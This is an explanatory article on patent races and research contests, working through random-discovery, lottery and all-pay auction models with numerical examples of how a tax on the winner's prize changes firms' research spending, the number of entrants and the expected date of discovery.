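# Taxing the prize in patent races and research contests

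## What a patent race is and what taxing the prize means

In a patent race, firms compete to make the same discovery, and the first to succeed takes most or all of the reward. The reward is typically a patent, which lets its owner exclude others from using the invention for a fixed number of years, though secrecy or a head start in the market can serve a similar purpose. Economists have modeled such races mathematically since the late 1970s, along with a wider class of contests in which rivals spend money to win something only one of them can have. A tax on the winner's reward makes winning worth less. Whether firms then spend less, how many still enter and how much later the discovery comes depend on the rules of the race and on how each firm expects its rivals to respond.

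In *Patent races*, Belleflamme (2014) describes two or more firms pursuing the same goal, a new product or process. The pursuit is a race because somebody loses. In *Patent Races and Market Structure*, an Oxford thesis that compares the early models, Vickers (1985) separates such tournaments from research competition in which a firm that spends a little more ends up with slightly lower costs. Firms in a race have reason to fear coming second. In *The Nature and Function of the Patent System*, Kitch (1977) pointed out that several people quite often invent the same thing independently. Once a discovery comes within reach, many may search for it, and searchers with similar resources will find it at about the same time. Under the American rules Kitch described, a first discoverer who was slow to apply for a patent could even lose the right to use the discovery.

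### How one firm's spending hurts another

Suppose two drug companies, A and B, are looking for the same compound. The first to find it will earn profits worth 100 million dollars, valued at the date of discovery, and the other will get nothing. Each has a discovery rate (h), the chance of making the discovery per unit of time given that nobody has made it yet, of 0.1 per year. Each company therefore has roughly one chance in ten of success in the coming year. The two rates add up to 0.2 per year, so the discovery takes an average of 1/0.2, or five, years. Because their rates are equal, each company is equally likely to be first.

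Now A enlarges its laboratory and doubles its rate to 0.2. The expected wait falls to three years and four months. A's chance of being first rises to two in three, and B's falls to one in three, although B has changed nothing.

To value this, a firm has to discount, which means counting later money as worth less today. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a dollar due in a year is worth about 95 cents now. At that rate, each company's chance at the prize was worth 40 million dollars before A's expansion. Afterwards, A's chance is worth about 57 million and B's about 29 million. Of A's 17 million gain, more than 11 million came from B and less than 6 million from the earlier date. A would still be willing to pay up to 17 million for the larger laboratory.

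Bryan and Williams write in *Innovation*, a 2021 handbook chapter, that inventors ignore how their research lowers the expected return of others pursuing the same product. This does not imply that there is too much research overall. The chapter also reviews evidence that society gains much more from research than the firms that pay for it do, even after accounting for racing.

### Three ways to model the race

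The two drug companies are in a random-discovery race, in which spending raises a firm's discovery rate and chance decides who is first. In the version by Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, each firm spends an amount x once, at the start. Write V for the prize, r for the discount rate and H for the discovery rates of all the firms added together. A firm's expected profit is then

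h(x)V / (r + H) − x

A rival's spending enters this formula only through H, and a larger H lowers every other firm's chance of winning. The model also assumes that each firm's luck is independent and that experience doesn't help, so a laboratory that has searched without success for ten years is no closer to a discovery than one that opened yesterday with the same budget. Models of this kind are appealing because they can be solved, but Vickers remarks that they are not, strictly speaking, models of races, since past effort matters in a race.

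An all-pay auction removes the luck. The highest spender wins for certain, while everyone bears their own costs. A firm's profit is

V − x if it spends the most, and −x otherwise

A firm that loses a research race cannot recover what it spent on research, unlike a losing bidder in an ordinary auction, who pays nothing. Assuming that the outcome of research is certain seems extreme, since nobody knows in advance what will work. The assumption is more reasonable if all the firms face the same unknowns and are delayed equally by them, because, as Vickers notes, perfectly correlated uncertainty is in many ways like no uncertainty.

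In a lottery contest, a firm's chance of winning equals its share of total effort. If X is the spending of all the firms together, expected profit is

(x / X)V − x

The lottery contest works like a raffle in which each dollar buys one ticket. The model comes from the economist Gordon Tullock. *The theory of contests*, a survey by Corchón, applies the same framework to lawsuits, lobbying, elections and wars as well as patents. The lottery contest leaves out time, and someone always wins the prize. Otherwise it closely resembles the random-discovery race, where a firm's chance of being first is its share of the total discovery rate. *The strategic equivalence of rent-seeking, innovation, and patent-race games* (Baye and Hoppe, 2003) derives contest formulas of the lottery type from models of innovation tournaments and patent races.

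Economists get predictions from these models by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of spending levels at which no firm could do better by changing its own spending while the others keep theirs. In a lottery contest with two firms and a prize of 100 million dollars, each firm spends 25 million in equilibrium, wins half the time and expects a profit of 25 million. Neither would change its spending alone, because spending 30 million would reduce its expected profit to about 24.5 million and spending 20 million would reduce it to about 24.4 million.

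An equilibrium need not be good for the firms. If both spent only 10 million, each would still win half the time and expect 40 million. But each could then do better by outspending the other, so the low spending does not last unless something enforces it.

### Where the models came from

Before these models, economists mostly worried that firms do too little research, because others copy a discovery and the inventor captures only part of its value. Two papers suggested that firms may instead do too much.

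Barzel's *Optimal timing of innovations* (1968) is about when innovations should happen. As Kitch recounts, Barzel compared technological opportunities to fisheries and oil pools, which people exhaust too quickly when nobody owns them. Haddock's *First Possession Versus Optimal Timing* (1986) adapted Barzel's numerical example to farmland. A farmer in the East earns 200 a year. The same resources on an empty plot in the West would earn 200 in some future year t, and the figure rises by 10 every year. The best plan is to move west in year t. But if the land belongs to whoever occupies it first, a farmer who waits until then will find somebody on it. Moving one year early loses only 10 and secures the surplus of every later year, so someone will do it, and someone else will therefore move two years early. At a discount rate of 10%, this continues until the land is occupied ten years too early,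 when the losses of the early years exactly cancel the later gains and the race has used up the entire surplus.

As a remedy, Barzel suggested that the exclusive right to develop an opportunity be granted or auctioned before the race begins. Kitch answered that patents already work this way, since an inventor can obtain one long before the invention is commercially useful. Duffy (2004), in *Rethinking the Prospect Theory of Patents*, later defended racing itself, arguing that it limits monopoly profits and leaves more of the benefit to consumers.

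Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, reached a related conclusion without modelling a race. In his example, identical traders own claims to next year's corn. If one of them learns privately what the harvest will be, he can trade at today's prices and make a large profit. If everybody learns it at once, prices adjust and they all end up with the corn they had before. The community would have no reason to pay for information that is worth a great deal to one person. An inventor can be in the same position as the informed trader. Eli Whitney, who patented the cotton gin in 1794, might have speculated on the price of cotton or of the land that grew it. So the private gain from knowing first can exceed the social value of the knowledge, and people may spend too much on finding out. Where information also improves production, the private gain can be larger or smaller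 than the social value.

Loury (1979) modeled these concerns as a game between a given number of firms, each choosing its best response to the others. Firms in that model pay for all their research at the outset. Lee and Wilde's 1980 reformulation, also titled *Market structure and innovation*, has them pay continuously until one succeeds, which reverses the effect of extra rivals on how intensively each firm does research. Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz published a model close to Loury's in 1980, and Jennifer Reinganum soon let firms vary their effort over time.

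The other two families grew out of the study of rent-seeking, which is spending money to obtain a privilege such as a monopoly. In their textbook *Contests*, Beviá and Corchón credit the lottery formula to Tullock's 1980 work and the all-pay auction to Arye Hillman and John Riley in 1989. More recently, Klein, Marlats and Menager (2026) studied a race in which research results take time to appear, and found that firms alternate between periods of declining investment and complete breaks.

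### Taxing the prize

The prize (V) is the private value of winning the race, before tax. The social value of the discovery (W) is its worth to everyone, including the winner. A prize tax takes a share t of the prize, so the winner keeps (1 − t)V. Unless stated otherwise, firms cannot deduct their research costs, and losers get nothing. A company that spends $25 million and loses the race is out the full $25 million at any tax rate.

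In each of the three formulas, the tax replaces V with (1 − t)V and leaves the cost x unchanged. To the racers, a $100 million prize taxed at 40% is equivalent to an untaxed prize of $60 million. We can therefore use the classic papers on patent races, which focus little on taxation but a lot on the effects of a larger or smaller V.

It also means that a government can tax the prize without calling it a tax. The simplest way is to shorten the patent. If an invention earns 10 million dollars a year and the discount rate is 5%, a twenty-year patent is worth about 126 million dollars at the date of discovery, and a ten-year patent about 79 million. Halving the term therefore has the same effect on V as a 38% prize tax. The reduction is less than half because profits in the second decade are discounted more heavily.

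A compulsory licence, which obliges the patent owner to let others use the invention for a set fee, reduces the yearly profit instead. If competition from licensees cuts that profit from 10 million to 7 million, V falls by 30%. A windfall levy that takes half of any yearly profit above 4 million has the same effect.

The equivalence holds only for the winner. A tax raises revenue for the treasury, whereas a shorter patent mostly benefits customers and imitators. A compulsory licence may also leave the losers better off. This matters because a firm's incentive to race is the winner-loser gap, the difference between what it gets if it wins and what it gets if it loses. The gap equals the prize when losers get nothing, but *Publish or Perish*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, warns that the loser of a patent race can lose a large part of its existing revenue, or even its place in the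 market.

When losing costs money, a prize tax shrinks the gap between winning and losing by less than the tax rate. If winning brings 100 million dollars and losing costs 50 million, the gap is 150 million. A 40% tax on the prize lowers it to 110 million, a fall of about 27%.

Such a tax can affect how much each firm spends, how many firms take part, the expected date of the discovery, and the total resources the firms use. These outcomes need not move in the same direction. In Loury's model, for instance, adding firms leads each one to spend less but still brings the discovery forward.

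When firms pay as they go, the resources used up also differ from the pace of spending, because they depend on how long the race lasts. Two firms that each spend 4 million dollars a year over an expected wait of five years use up 40 million between them. If each spent 6 million a year and the expected wait fell to three years, they would use up only 36 million. Economists often express the total as rent dissipation, the share of the prize that the racers together spend. It was one half in the lottery contest with two firms, while in the rush for Haddock's western farm the settlers dissipated the farm's full value.

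## Races decided by chance: how a tax changes spending and speed

In a random-discovery race with a fixed number of firms, a prize tax makes every firm spend less and delays the discovery. The length of the delay depends on when the firms pay for their research. In the example below, with three identical firms and a 50% tax, the expected wait grows by about 40% if each firm pays the whole cost at the start, and roughly doubles if each firm pays year by year until one succeeds.

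### Paying the whole cost at the start

In Loury's race, each of n identical firms makes a single payment x, which buys it a discovery rate h(x) for as long as the race lasts. Returns may increase at first, since half a laboratory may be of little use, but beyond some level of spending each dollar adds less to the discovery rate than the one before.

Write a for the combined discovery rate of a firm's rivals. The chance that nobody has made the discovery by time s is then e^(−(a + h)s), where e is about 2.718. In the next short interval, of length ds, the firm wins with probability h ds. Winning brings it the after-tax prize, (1 − t)V, and discounting at the rate r multiplies the value of that prize at the start of the race by e^(−rs). Adding up over every possible date and subtracting the cost gives the firm's expected profit:

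(1 − t)V · h / (a + h + r) − x

A firm does best by raising x until the last dollar adds exactly one dollar to its expected winnings. Differentiating the profit formula gives this first-order condition:

(1 − t)V · h′(x) · (a + r) / (a + h + r)² = 1

Here h′(x) is how much one more dollar raises the discovery rate. The fraction after it is how much an increase in that rate improves the firm's discounted chance at the prize.

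In equilibrium all the firms choose the same x, so a equals (n − 1)h. Their rates add up to nh, and the expected date of discovery is 1/(nh). A tax lowers the left side of the condition, so the firms spend less until it equals one again. Lower spending raises the left side by increasing both h′(x), because returns diminish, and the fraction, because an increase in one firm's rate has a larger effect when all the firms are slow.

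For a numerical example, measure money in millions of dollars and let h(x) = 0.1√x per year. A firm that spends 1 million has a discovery rate of 0.1, and it must spend 4 million to reach 0.2. There are three firms, the prize is 100 million and the discount rate is 5%. With these numbers h′(x) equals 0.005/h, and the condition becomes

0.5(2h + 0.05) = h(3h + 0.05)²

The solution is h = 0.329. Each firm spends 10.8 million, the three rates add up to 0.987, and the discovery takes 1.01 years on average. A 50% tax replaces the 0.5 on the left with 0.25. h then falls to 0.231, each firm spends 5.4 million, and the expected wait is 1.44 years. The tax therefore halves spending but lengthens the wait by only 42%. The chance that the race is still undecided after two years rises from 14% to 25%.

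Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, used a similar model to compare how fast firms do research, how many laboratories they run and how much risk they take under different kinds of competition. They simplified the firms' reasoning, as Vickers explains. Each firm ignores its own influence on the total discovery rate, much as a small farmer ignores the effect of his harvest on the price of wheat. The first-order condition shrinks to

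(1 − t)V · h′(x) = r + H

where H is again the total discovery rate. Firms that reason this way spend more, because each overlooks that its extra effort competes partly with its own existing chance of winning. In the example each would spend 16 million without the tax and 7.9 million with it. The expected wait would go from 0.83 to 1.19 years, an increase of 43%. The simplification changes the level of spending a good deal, but hardly changes the proportional effect of the tax.

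### Paying until somebody wins

A laboratory's largest costs are often salaries and supplies, which it can stop paying for once the race is over. Lee and Wilde therefore let x be a rate of spending, say in millions of dollars a year, which every firm keeps up until one of them makes the discovery. A firm may also pay a fixed cost F at the start. Its expected profit is

[(1 − t)V · h − x] / (a + h + r) − F

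The chance of winning has the same formula as before, but x is now also divided by the denominator, because a firm with faster rivals expects to pay for a shorter time.

The condition for the best spending rate has a simple interpretation. Let Π be the expected profit from being in the race, leaving out F, which the firm has already paid. One more dollar a year raises the chance of winning, per year, by h′(x). A firm that wins gains the after-tax prize but gives up Π, since there is no longer a race to be in. The last dollar is just worth spending when

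h′(x) · [(1 − t)V − Π] = 1

The fixed cost F does not appear in this condition, so it has no effect on how intensively a participating firm does research, though it can affect whether a firm takes part.

The condition also explains why the two models predict opposite effects from an extra rival. An extra rival lowers Π, so a firm has less to lose from the race ending and more reason to try to end it, and it spends at a higher rate. In the race with payment at the start, a firm cannot recover any of its money when a rival succeeds early. An extra rival mainly makes it more likely that additional research will be wasted, so each firm spends less.

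The second effect has an exception. With the prize held fixed, more rivalry raises a firm's upfront spending if the firm's own discovery rate exceeds a + r, meaning that it exceeds its rivals' combined rate by more than r. That can't happen among two or more identical firms, but it matters when a lone firm gains its first rival. In the example, a lone firm would spend $6.8 million, while two firms would spend $12.4 million each. Adding more firms after that reduces spending per firm. The following table gives the untaxed equilibrium for different fixed numbers of firms, with no fixed cost and money in millions of dollars.

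| Number of firms | Paid at the start: cost per firm | Paid at the start: expected wait | Paid yearly: cost per firm per year | Paid yearly: expected total cost per firm | Paid yearly: expected wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.4 | 1.42 years | 12.1 | 17.4 | 1.44 years |
| 3 | 10.8 | 1.01 years | 16.4 | 13.5 | 0.82 years |
| 6 | 6.8 | 0.64 years | 20.7 | 7.6 | 0.37 years |

In their 1982 survey of this literature, Morton Kamien and Nancy Schwartz described the two results on rivalry as opposite. Vickers calls that somewhat misleading, because one result is about a lump sum and the other about a rate. He cites Reinganum's observation that a firm's expected total outlay can fall as rivals are added even though its yearly spending rises. In the example, going from two firms to six raises each firm's yearly spending by about 70%, but it shortens the race so much that each firm's expected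 total outlay falls by more than half.

Lee and Wilde found that their change to the timing of costs overturned two of Loury's four main conclusions. One was that firms spend less when they have more rivals, and the other was about the scale at which firms operate under free entry. His two conclusions about whether the race is socially wasteful survived.

In both models, each firm chooses x once and sticks to it. This restriction matters little when firms pay as they go, because a firm that could revise its spending would have no reason to. Past research does not help, so if nobody has succeeded after a year, the remaining race is identical to the original. *On the Trail of Lost Pennies* (2022), a mathematical paper about games in which players pay to pull a counter towards their own side, therefore treats the race as a tug-of-war with a single turn.

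Reinganum's model, in which firms can vary their effort over time, seems to contradict this, because effort rises as the race goes on. Vickers traced the rise to two assumptions. The first is that firms discount their costs but not the prize, so the prize becomes more attractive relative to the cost of pursuing it. The second is that the race ends on a final date. When he discounted the prize as well and moved the final date further and further into the future, effort became constant, at exactly the level that Lee and Wilde's model gives for the same costs.

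### The 50% tax in both races

When the three firms in the example pay as they go, with no fixed cost, their discovery rate solves a quadratic equation:

2.5h² − 0.95h − 0.025 = 0

With a 50% tax, the equation is 2.5h² − 0.45h − 0.0125 = 0. The next table compares the solutions with those for payment at the start, with money in millions of dollars.

| | Paid at the start, no tax | Paid at the start, 50% tax | Paid yearly, no tax | Paid yearly, 50% tax |
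|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending per firm | 10.8 | 5.4 | 16.4 a year | 4.2 a year |
| Discovery rate per firm | 0.329 | 0.231 | 0.405 | 0.204 |
| Expected wait | 1.01 years | 1.44 years | 0.82 years | 1.63 years |
| Expected total spending, all firms | 32.5 | 16.1 | 40.5 | 20.4 |

When firms pay yearly, the tax cuts their spending rate by 74% and lengthens the expected wait for the discovery by 98%. It also makes this race the slower of the two, although it would be the faster one without the tax.

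Total spending over the whole race falls by about half in both cases. When firms pay yearly, that total is the spending rate multiplied by the length of the race. The race becomes about twice as long, so the rate has to fall by about three quarters for the total to halve.

The tax slows the race much more when firms pay as they go than when they pay at the start, because it takes away more of what a firm gains by raising its discovery rate. If a firm pays at the start, raising its rate by 0.01 is worth about $660,000 without the tax and $460,000 with it. The value falls by only 30%, although the prize has halved, because the taxed race is slower, so the extra 0.01 is larger relative to the rivals' rates and benefits the firm for longer. A firm that pays as it goes also has to pay for the extra 0.01 for longer, which cancels this advantage. The increase is then worth about $810,000 a year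 without the tax and $410,000 a year with it, so its value halves along with the prize.

The firms' reactions to one another widen the difference. If a firm's after-tax prize halved while its rivals kept spending as before, a firm that pays at the start would cut its spending from 10.8 to 4.4 million, and a firm that pays yearly would cut its yearly spending from 16.4 to 4.9 million. But the rivals face the tax too and also cut back. For the firm that pays at the start, this makes research more attractive, and its spending recovers to 5.4 million. For the firm that pays yearly, it raises the value of staying in the race relative to the prize, so the firm has less reason to hurry and cuts further, to 4.2 million.

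So a government that knew the size of the prize and the number of firms would also need to know how the firms pay for research to predict the delay. Most real projects involve both upfront and ongoing costs. Vickers set out a general version in which a firm buys equipment K at the start and then employs researchers L until the race ends, and its discovery rate depends on both. He found that even the effect of extra rivals is ambiguous in this version.

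The effect of a tax is easier to calculate if the discovery rate is proportional to the fourth root of K times the fourth root of L. Doubling both inputs then raises the rate by a factor of √2, just as doubling x does in the example. With very little discounting, a 50% tax lengthens the expected wait by 59%, compared with 41% when firms pay for everything at the start and 100% when they pay for everything as they go.

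### How diminishing returns separate spending from speed

When a firm cuts its spending, its discovery rate falls by a smaller percentage, because the first dollars it gives up are the least productive. With the square root, a firm that halves its spending keeps 71% of its discovery rate. To cover other research technologies, let h be proportional to x^b, where b is between 0 and 1 (the square root is b = 0.5). A 1% increase in spending then raises the discovery rate by about b percent. Returns diminish faster the smaller b is, so a given percentage cut in spending slows discovery less.

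If the discount rate is close to zero, the first-order conditions give simple rules. With payment at the start, spending is proportional to the after-tax prize, whatever the value of b, and the discovery rate is proportional to the prize raised to the power b. With continuing payment, spending is proportional to the prize raised to the power 1/(1 − b), and the discovery rate to the prize raised to the power b/(1 − b). The effects of a 50% tax follow:

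| b | Paid at the start: fall in spending | Paid at the start: increase in expected wait | Paid yearly: fall in spending rate | Paid yearly: increase in expected wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 50% | 23% | 63% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 41% | 75% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 50% | 74% | 97% | 1,500% |

None of these figures depends on the number of firms, as long as there are at least two and the tax drives none of them out of the race.

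When b is small, a tax can save a lot of money with little delay. Firms in the top row were spending much of their money on small gains in speed, so if they pay at the start, the tax halves their spending and lengthens the wait by only about a quarter. When b is large, the saving comes with a long delay, and its length depends heavily on when firms pay. A race in the bottom row with an expected wait of one year would last about 21 months under the tax if the firms paid at the start, and sixteen years if they paid as they went.

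The last figure is extreme because returns in the bottom row barely diminish. With b = 0.8, a firm has to cut its spending sharply before the remaining dollars are productive enough to be worth spending on a prize half as large. If returns did not diminish at all, firms that pay yearly would want to spend without limit whenever a dollar of research was worth more than it cost, and would otherwise spend nothing. A tax would then either have no effect or end the research. Loury's model excludes this case by assuming that the return to a further dollar eventually shrinks towards zero.

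### When a race is equivalent to a lottery

The lottery contest is much easier to solve than a patent race. Economists can use it to study patent races if the two games are strategically equivalent, meaning that the same choices lead to the same payoffs in both. Anything proved about how firms behave in one game then holds in the other. Baye and Hoppe worked out when the lottery contest is equivalent to the kind of patent race that Dasgupta and Stiglitz studied, and when it is equivalent to a research tournament.

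Suppose that the firms in a patent race pay at the start and are so patient that r is practically zero. Expected profit is then

(1 − t)V · h / (a + h) − x

If the discovery rate is also proportional to spending, the firm's chance of being first, h/(a + h), equals its share of total spending, x/X, and the formula is that of the lottery contest. Hinnosaar (2018), in *Optimal Sequential Contests*, goes through the same steps. If the rate is instead proportional to x^b, the race is equivalent to a more general version of Tullock's contest, in which each firm's number of tickets is its spending raised to the power b. In equilibrium each firm spends

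b · (n − 1)/n² · (1 − t)V

For the three firms in the example, this comes to 11.1 million without the tax and 5.6 million with it. The exact figures were 10.8 and 5.4, so the lottery is a good approximation even at a discount rate of 5%.

In a research tournament, a sponsor announces a prize and a deadline, each firm develops as many ideas as it is willing to pay for, and the firm with the best idea at the deadline wins. Baye and Hoppe used a 1999 model by Richard Fullerton and Preston McAfee, in which every idea is a random draw from the same distribution. Each draw is equally likely to be the best, so a firm that pays for 6 of 20 draws wins with probability 6/20. If all draws cost the same and the prize is fixed, the tournament is a lottery contest.

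In a tournament with a fixed deadline, a prize tax lowers the quality of the winning idea rather than delaying it. Suppose an idea's quality is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The best of 20 ideas then has an expected quality of 0.95. If a tax halves the number of ideas to 10, the expected quality of the best one falls to 0.91. Because of diminishing returns, the loss in results is again much smaller than the loss in effort.

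The equivalence also means that results about lotteries apply to races. Hinnosaar studied what happens when some firms see what others have invested before choosing their own investment. Earlier firms invest more to discourage later ones, and total investment rises. Ten firms that choose simultaneously spend a total of 90% of the prize, while four that choose one after another spend 91%. These shares do not depend on the size of the prize, so a 50% tax halves total investment in both cases.

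A race is no longer equivalent to a lottery when firms have continuing costs. If a firm pays yearly and does not discount, its expected cost is x/(a + h), which depends on its rivals' discovery rates. The buyer of a lottery ticket pays the same however many tickets other people buy.

Discounting matters too, although a race with discounting still resembles a lottery. The expected profit of a firm that pays at the start is the same as in a lottery for a prize of

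(1 − t)V · H / (r + H)

This prize grows with the firms' total discovery rate H, because the winner collects sooner in a faster race. The adjustment is small in the example, where the factor H/(r + H) is 0.95 without the tax and 0.93 with it.

The adjustment becomes large when the discovery is remote. Suppose that research is ten times less productive, so that h = 0.01√x, and that the three firms pay at the start. The expected wait is now 11.5 years without the tax. A 50% tax cuts spending by 56% instead of half and raises the wait to 17.4 years, an increase of 51%. If research is less productive still, so that r is much larger than H, expected profit is approximately

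(1 − t)V · h / r − x

Rivals' discovery rates have dropped out of the calculation, so discounting now limits the value of additional research, rather than the chance that a rival gets there first. A slower race therefore does little to raise that value, and the effect that protected speed in the original example disappears. Spending falls by close to 75% and the expected wait nearly doubles, as happens when firms pay year by year.

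## Races won by the biggest spender

If the firm that spends the most is certain to win, a tax that takes the same share of every firm's prize cuts spending in proportion, so a 50% tax halves it. A tax that falls only on the stronger firm can raise spending, because it makes the contest more even. Suppose that winning is worth 100 million dollars to one firm and 50 million to its rival. Together they will spend 37.5 million on average. A 50% tax on both lowers this to 18.75 million, but a 50% tax on the stronger firm alone raises it to 50 million.

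### A race with a known finishing date

Besides their random-discovery race, Dasgupta and Stiglitz studied one without uncertainty. A firm that spends x makes the discovery at a definite date T(x), and more spending brings an earlier date. A firm that knows it will come second has no reason to spend anything. With free entry, this leaves a single active firm, and that firm earns no profit. If it planned a budget small enough to leave a profit, an outsider could spend slightly more, finish slightly earlier and take nearly all of that profit. The active firm is safe only when its budget uses up the whole discounted prize:

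x = (1 − t)V · e^(−rT(x))

Suppose the prize is $100 million, the discount rate is 5%, and a firm that spends x million dollars finishes in T(x) = 40/√x years. Spending $16 million then means finishing in ten years, and spending $64 million means finishing in five. Without a tax, the threat of entry makes the active firm spend $80 million and finish in 4.5 years, although no rival actually enters. If it had no potential rivals, it would spend only about $15 million, take about ten years and expect a profit of $45 million.

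A 50% tax lowers the active firm's budget to 35.8 million and delays the discovery to 6.7 years. Spending falls by 55%, slightly more than the prize does, because the winner of a slower race also collects later.

This outcome requires the active firm to commit to a budget before the others decide. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* notes that, in models without uncertainty, if firms can adjust their spending along the way, even a tiny lead might deter rivals while the leader works at a monopolist's pace. If all the firms chose their budgets at the same time, a lone firm spending 80 million would have done better to spend 15 million.

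### Why firms randomize

The all-pay auction models firms that choose their budgets at the same time. It leaves out dates and treats the prize as fixed. No pair of fixed budgets is stable, because at least one firm could do better by changing its own. Suppose firms A and B both value winning at 100 million. If A spends 30 million, B's best reply is to spend slightly more, and A's best reply is then to spend slightly more than B. This can continue until one firm spends 100 million. The other then does best to spend nothing, but in that case the first could have won with a few dollars.

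An equilibrium does exist if the firms choose their budgets at random. They don't have to actually randomize, as long as neither firm can predict the other's budget and each assigns the right probability to every amount the other might spend.

Let v1 and v2 be what winning is worth to firm 1 and firm 2 after any tax, with v1 the larger. Firm 2 never spends more than v2, because it would then lose money even if it won. Firm 1 can therefore guarantee a win by spending v2, so its expected profit must be at least v1 − v2. Firm 1 must expect this much even from the smallest budgets it uses, so it must sometimes win with them, which can happen only if firm 2 sometimes spends nothing. A firm that randomizes must expect the same profit from every budget it uses, and firm 2 earns nothing when it spends nothing, so firm 2's expected profit is zero.

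Write G1(x) for the probability that firm 1 spends x or less, and G2(x) for the same probability for firm 2. A firm that spends x wins if its rival spends less, so for budgets between zero and v2:

v2 · G1(x) − x = 0, which gives G1(x) = x/v2

v1 · G2(x) − x = v1 − v2, which gives G2(x) = (v1 − v2 + x)/v1

Firm 1 is equally likely to spend any amount from zero to v2, and it spends v2/2 on average. Firm 2 spends nothing with probability (v1 − v2)/v1 and otherwise behaves like firm 1, so its average is v2²/(2v1). Expected total spending is the sum of the two:

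v2(v1 + v2) / (2v1)

If the prize is worth 100 million to firm 1 and 50 million to firm 2, firm 1 spends an average of 25 million, wins three times out of four and expects a profit of 50 million. Firm 2 stays out half the time, spends an average of 12.5 million and expects no profit. If the prize were worth 100 million to both, each firm would spend an average of 50 million. Their combined spending would then average the full value of the prize, compared with half in a lottery contest.

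Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, worked out the equilibria for any number of firms. If every firm values winning differently, only the two that value it most spend anything. If three or more share the highest value, there are infinitely many equilibria, but expected total spending always equals the prize and no firm expects a profit. If one strong firm faces several equally weak challengers, expected total spending depends on which equilibrium the firms play. With values of 100, 50 and 50 million, it is 37.5 million if one challenger stays out and 36.2 million if both challengers behave alike, so a second challenger doesn't raise the total and may lower it slightly.

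The firms must also choose their budgets without seeing each other's. Konrad and Leininger (2005) found that when firms choose one after another, the firm with the lowest costs wins in the most prominent equilibrium and no firm spends anything. A tax on the prize could not reduce spending any further in that case.

### A tax on every firm

A tax at rate t on both firms multiplies v1 and v2, and therefore total spending, by (1 − t). The ratio of v1 to v2 does not change, so firm 1 still wins three times out of four and firm 2 still stays out half the time.

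In the example, a 50% tax raises 43.75 million on average. Of this, 25 million comes out of firm 1's profit, and the firms would otherwise have spent the other 18.75 million on research. If the firms were equally strong, all of the tax would come from reduced research spending, because neither would expect a profit even without the tax.

Research results may fall by less than spending. Suppose costs are convex, meaning each additional unit of research effort costs more than the one before, and effort e costs e². The firm with the larger budget still wins, so the equilibrium budgets are the same as before and a 50% tax halves them. But half the money buys 71% of the effort, as it did with square-root returns in the random-discovery race. If effort e costs e³, half the money buys 79%.

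In *Subsidy and taxation in all-pay auctions under incomplete information*, Minchuk and Sela (2023) considered firms that know how much winning is worth to them but not to their rivals. They found that if costs are convex, an organizer that values both effort and tax revenue, such as a government, does better with a small tax than with none. Their later paper, *Carrots and sticks* (2024), examines taxes on the winner's net profit.

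A tax reduces spending more when the prize grows with spending. Bos and Ranger (2013), in *All-Pay Auctions with Polynomial Rewards*, studied contests in which additional research improves the final product as well as the chance of winning. In their model, neither firm spends more than the amount at which the weaker one would break even by winning. Suppose that for both firms the prize is 50 million plus half of whatever the winner spends. The maximum is then 100 million, because a winner who spent that much would receive the same amount back. A 50% tax takes half of the original 50 million and half of the reward for improving the product, which lowers the maximum to 33.3 million. Expected total spending falls by 61%, from 77.3 to 30.1 million.

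### A tax on the stronger firm alone

If the government taxes only firm 1, again at 50%, winning is worth $50 million to each firm. Costs are again proportional to effort. The table below compares the outcomes, with money in millions of dollars.

| | No tax | 50% tax on both | 50% tax on firm 1 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1's average spending | 25 | 12.5 | 25 |
| Firm 2's average spending | 12.5 | 6.25 | 25 |
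| Expected total spending | 37.5 | 18.75 | 50 |
| Winner's average spending | 29.2 | 14.6 | 33.3 |
| Firm 1's chance of winning | 75% | 75% | 50% |

The tax on firm 1 leaves firm 1's spending unchanged and doubles firm 2's. Firm 1's budgets still range from zero to v2, the most firm 2 would ever spend, because the tax doesn't change v2. But firm 2's decision to compete depends on how much firm 1 has at stake. Firm 2 stayed out half the time when firm 1 had 100 million at stake, and it always competes now that the tax has reduced firm 1's stake to 50 million. A tax that brings the firms' values closer together can therefore raise their total spending, which is called the levelling effect.

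Raising the tax rate on firm 1 above 50% makes it the weaker competitor and lowers the most that either firm will spend. At 60%, firm 1 keeps 40 million and total spending is 36 million, slightly below the untaxed level. In this example, any tax rate up to about 59% raises total spending above the untaxed level.

Total spending measures the resources that the race uses up, but it does not determine the date of the discovery. Only the winner's budget does, since the loser's research brings the date no closer. To find the winner's average budget, note that the winner spends x or less exactly when both firms do, which has probability G1(x) · G2(x). The average works out as

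v2/2 + v2²/(6v1)

Total spending is v2/2 + v2²/(2v1). A tax on firm 1 changes only the second term, which is a third as large in the formula for the winner's spending, so the winner's spending rises by only a third as much. In the table, total spending rises by 12.5 million and the winner's spending by about 4.2 million, so most of the additional money pays for the losing firm's research.

The levelling effect may disappear when luck affects the outcome. In a lottery contest between the same two firms, total spending is v1v2/(v1 + v2), which increases with both values. A 50% tax on firm 1 alone would reduce it from 33.3 million to 25 million. A firm with little at stake can always buy a small chance of winning, so it does not need a tax on its stronger rival to take part. A government would have to know how reliably the larger budget wins to predict even whether the tax would raise or lower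 total spending.

### Levies with a high threshold

Governments rarely tax one named firm, but a levy on profits above a high threshold can come close. Suppose that a levy takes half of any winnings above a threshold, and that the two firms would earn 100 and 50 million from winning. The outcome depends heavily on where the threshold lies:

| Threshold | Firm 1 keeps | Firm 2 keeps | Total spending | Winner's spending |
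|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 25 | 18.75 | 14.6 |
| 25 | 62.5 | 37.5 | 30 | 22.5 |
| 50 | 75 | 50 | 41.7 | 30.6 |
| 80 | 90 | 50 | 38.9 | 29.6 |
| No levy | 100 | 50 | 37.5 | 29.2 |

A levy that starts at 25 million slows the race, though less than a tax on the whole prize. One that starts at 50 million speeds it up, because it exempts firm 2 entirely. The levy raises total spending instead of lowering it once the threshold passes about 41 million, and does the same to the winner's spending above about 46 million. A government that raised the threshold to protect smaller firms could therefore speed up a race that the levy had been slowing.

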